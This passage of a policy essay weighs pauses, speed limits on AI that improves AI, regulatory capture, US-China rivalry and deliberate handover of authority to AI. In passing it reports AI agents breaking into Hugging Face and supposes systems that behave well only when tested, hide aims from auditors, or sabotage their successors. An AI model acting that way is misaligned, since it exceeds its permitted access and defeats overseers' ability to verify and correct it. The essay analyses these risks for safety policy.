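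Chan and colleagues list some of these tools. Regulators could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or prepare with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs. They could also require companies to test automated researchers on networks not connected to the internet, which might have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Researchers would work more slowly without online tools, but this would hold back research much less than stopping it.

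*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to look for misalignment before the model influenced its successor.

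Such a wait would delay research by less than its full length, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model made research twice as fast, a 90-day wait would delay the next model by 45 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 81 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delay when the feedback loop was strongest, which is when people would most need it. Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps.

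Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

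People who want a full stop reacted scathingly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI had begun to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add at most a year and a half, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

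If governments slow AI research but let the handover to AI continue, the eventual jump in capability could happen in a society that has lost more of its skilled staff and is less able to withstand it. A slowdown is therefore more useful if people also use the time to preserve their ability to manage without AI.

### The dispute over a pause

Christiano wants developers to go further and pause improvements to their algorithms. In his interview with Patel, he argues that they should not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from rivals such as China. Mowshowitz describes the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Security is easier to check, because experts can try to break in, while there is no agreed test for alignment.

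Amodei calls a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Delay does harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would lose a great deal of money in a long pause, so outsiders have reason to want evidence for his confidence beyond the company's own judgement.

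The AI Futures Project disputes that confidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) sets out such a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland's fallback, Plan B, is to resume research as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

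Plan A deals with foreign competition directly, but it depends on each side being able to check the other. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its power supply and count its chips. They would have far more trouble finding a better algorithm, which can fit in a text file. A deal could limit computers rather than algorithms, although better algorithms would gradually allow more progress with the same number of computers.

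How long a pause needs to be depends on how quickly researchers can learn to align superintelligent systems, which nobody has measured. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written by a philosopher at Anthropic in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress on safety and from the ability to evaluate risks. Restraint only provides time for the other two. If researchers made no progress during a pause, the same danger would return when it ended. Amodei thinks that when a pause was proposed in 2023, models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and that researchers can learn far more from today's models.

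Some people worry that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that much of AI's progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restore once investors had left. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. The two views are partly compatible, since investors could return after several years. Grace's argument is more persuasive on whether a pause would be permanent. That question matters most here because people could end a ten-year delay, though it would be a serious loss, but could not reverse extinction.

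One objection to pausing development now, raised in Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that people would still not understand what was at stake. Stronger systems might make the danger easier to see and an agreement easier to reach. But if Christiano's doubts about existing safeguards are right, waiting for a clearer warning is risky.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. He also said fears about AI were becoming "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their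 tech is safe*.

The worry about capture is reasonable. If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, a company with a research budget of $10 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with $30 million could not afford it. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Chan and colleagues mention a different abuse, in which a government uses badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.

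Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by applying the strictest rules only to companies at or near the frontier of automated research, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Start-ups that build products on existing models would then be exempt. Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it waited 14 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought the short wait would hurt the company much. But a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

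The federal government has shown little interest so far. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's later proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may make legislation more likely, but the president could still veto it.

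### Whether restraint helps rivals

If American companies were four months ahead of their Chinese rivals and began to wait 60 days after each new model, two delays could use up the whole lead unless the rivals waited too. The country that cared more about safety might then no longer have the most capable system, and the world would have gained little time.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the lead is worth. Building superintelligence first is not a victory if the developer loses control of it. A lead is also worth less if spies can copy the leading model, which is why Christiano puts security first. Restraint and security support each other, because a developer that moves more slowly gives thieves less to steal. A leading country that knew how far ahead it was could also use part of its lead to work on safety and still stay ahead.

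An agreement would be better for both sides if each feared losing control of AI more than it hoped to win. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, therefore argues that China also needs to become properly scared of AI. Patel concludes that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Those aims conflict to some extent, though the restrictions also lengthen the lead that would give American companies room to slow down. As a first step, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

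### Making a lead harder to turn into power

If a jump happens anyway, governments can try to stop whoever benefits from using it to gain power. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and better medical defences against engineered diseases. They also want rules requiring governments' AI systems to obey the law, and AI tools that help citizens detect and contest unlawful uses. To reduce the chance of war, countries could share information about incidents and state in advance how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded its automated research.

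These measures address premise 5, and some, such as stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics, would be valuable even if AI progress slowed down. But factories, laws and institutions take years to build, so governments have to pay for them before they know whether a jump is coming. Defensive tools can also help attackers, since a criminal can use the same software that a hospital uses to find security flaws. Good defences would still leave the gradual route open, because a society that is well protected against attack could hand over its institutions to AI voluntarily.

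### Deliberate handover

The opposite policy is to hand over authority on purpose, once there is good reason to trust the AI systems that would receive it. If Davidson is right that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, never doing so would also be a loss. The policy's success depends on the evidence that the systems can be trusted, because a mistake could be impossible to correct.

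A record of good behaviour is the natural place to start, but it has to be very long. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a serious mistake. Even that many trials would reveal little about a system that behaves well only while it suspects it is being tested.

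Researchers might also look beyond the system's behaviour for evidence by examining its internal workings, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They could test this method by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking auditors who didn't know the aim to find it. If the auditors often failed, a clean report on a real system would be weak evidence that it had no hidden aim. Developers could also extend the system's authority in stages, starting with decisions people can reverse and keeping staff who could take the work back. The last stage, in which reversal is no longer possible, would need much stronger evidence than the earlier ones.

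All this takes time, so people who worry about takeover fear a hurried handover most. Patel summarises Christiano's account of current plans as the hope that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. People would then rely on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe when they had the least time to check its work. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems, and that a misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successors.

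Small risks would also accumulate. If each generation of AI had a 95% chance of producing a successor with the intended aims, and errors were never corrected, the chance that the aims survived six generations would be only 74%. Before it automates its research, a company can prepare for this by publishing what evidence it would require for each further handover. If it waits until a rival is a month behind, it will be setting the standard when it has the most to gain from a low one.
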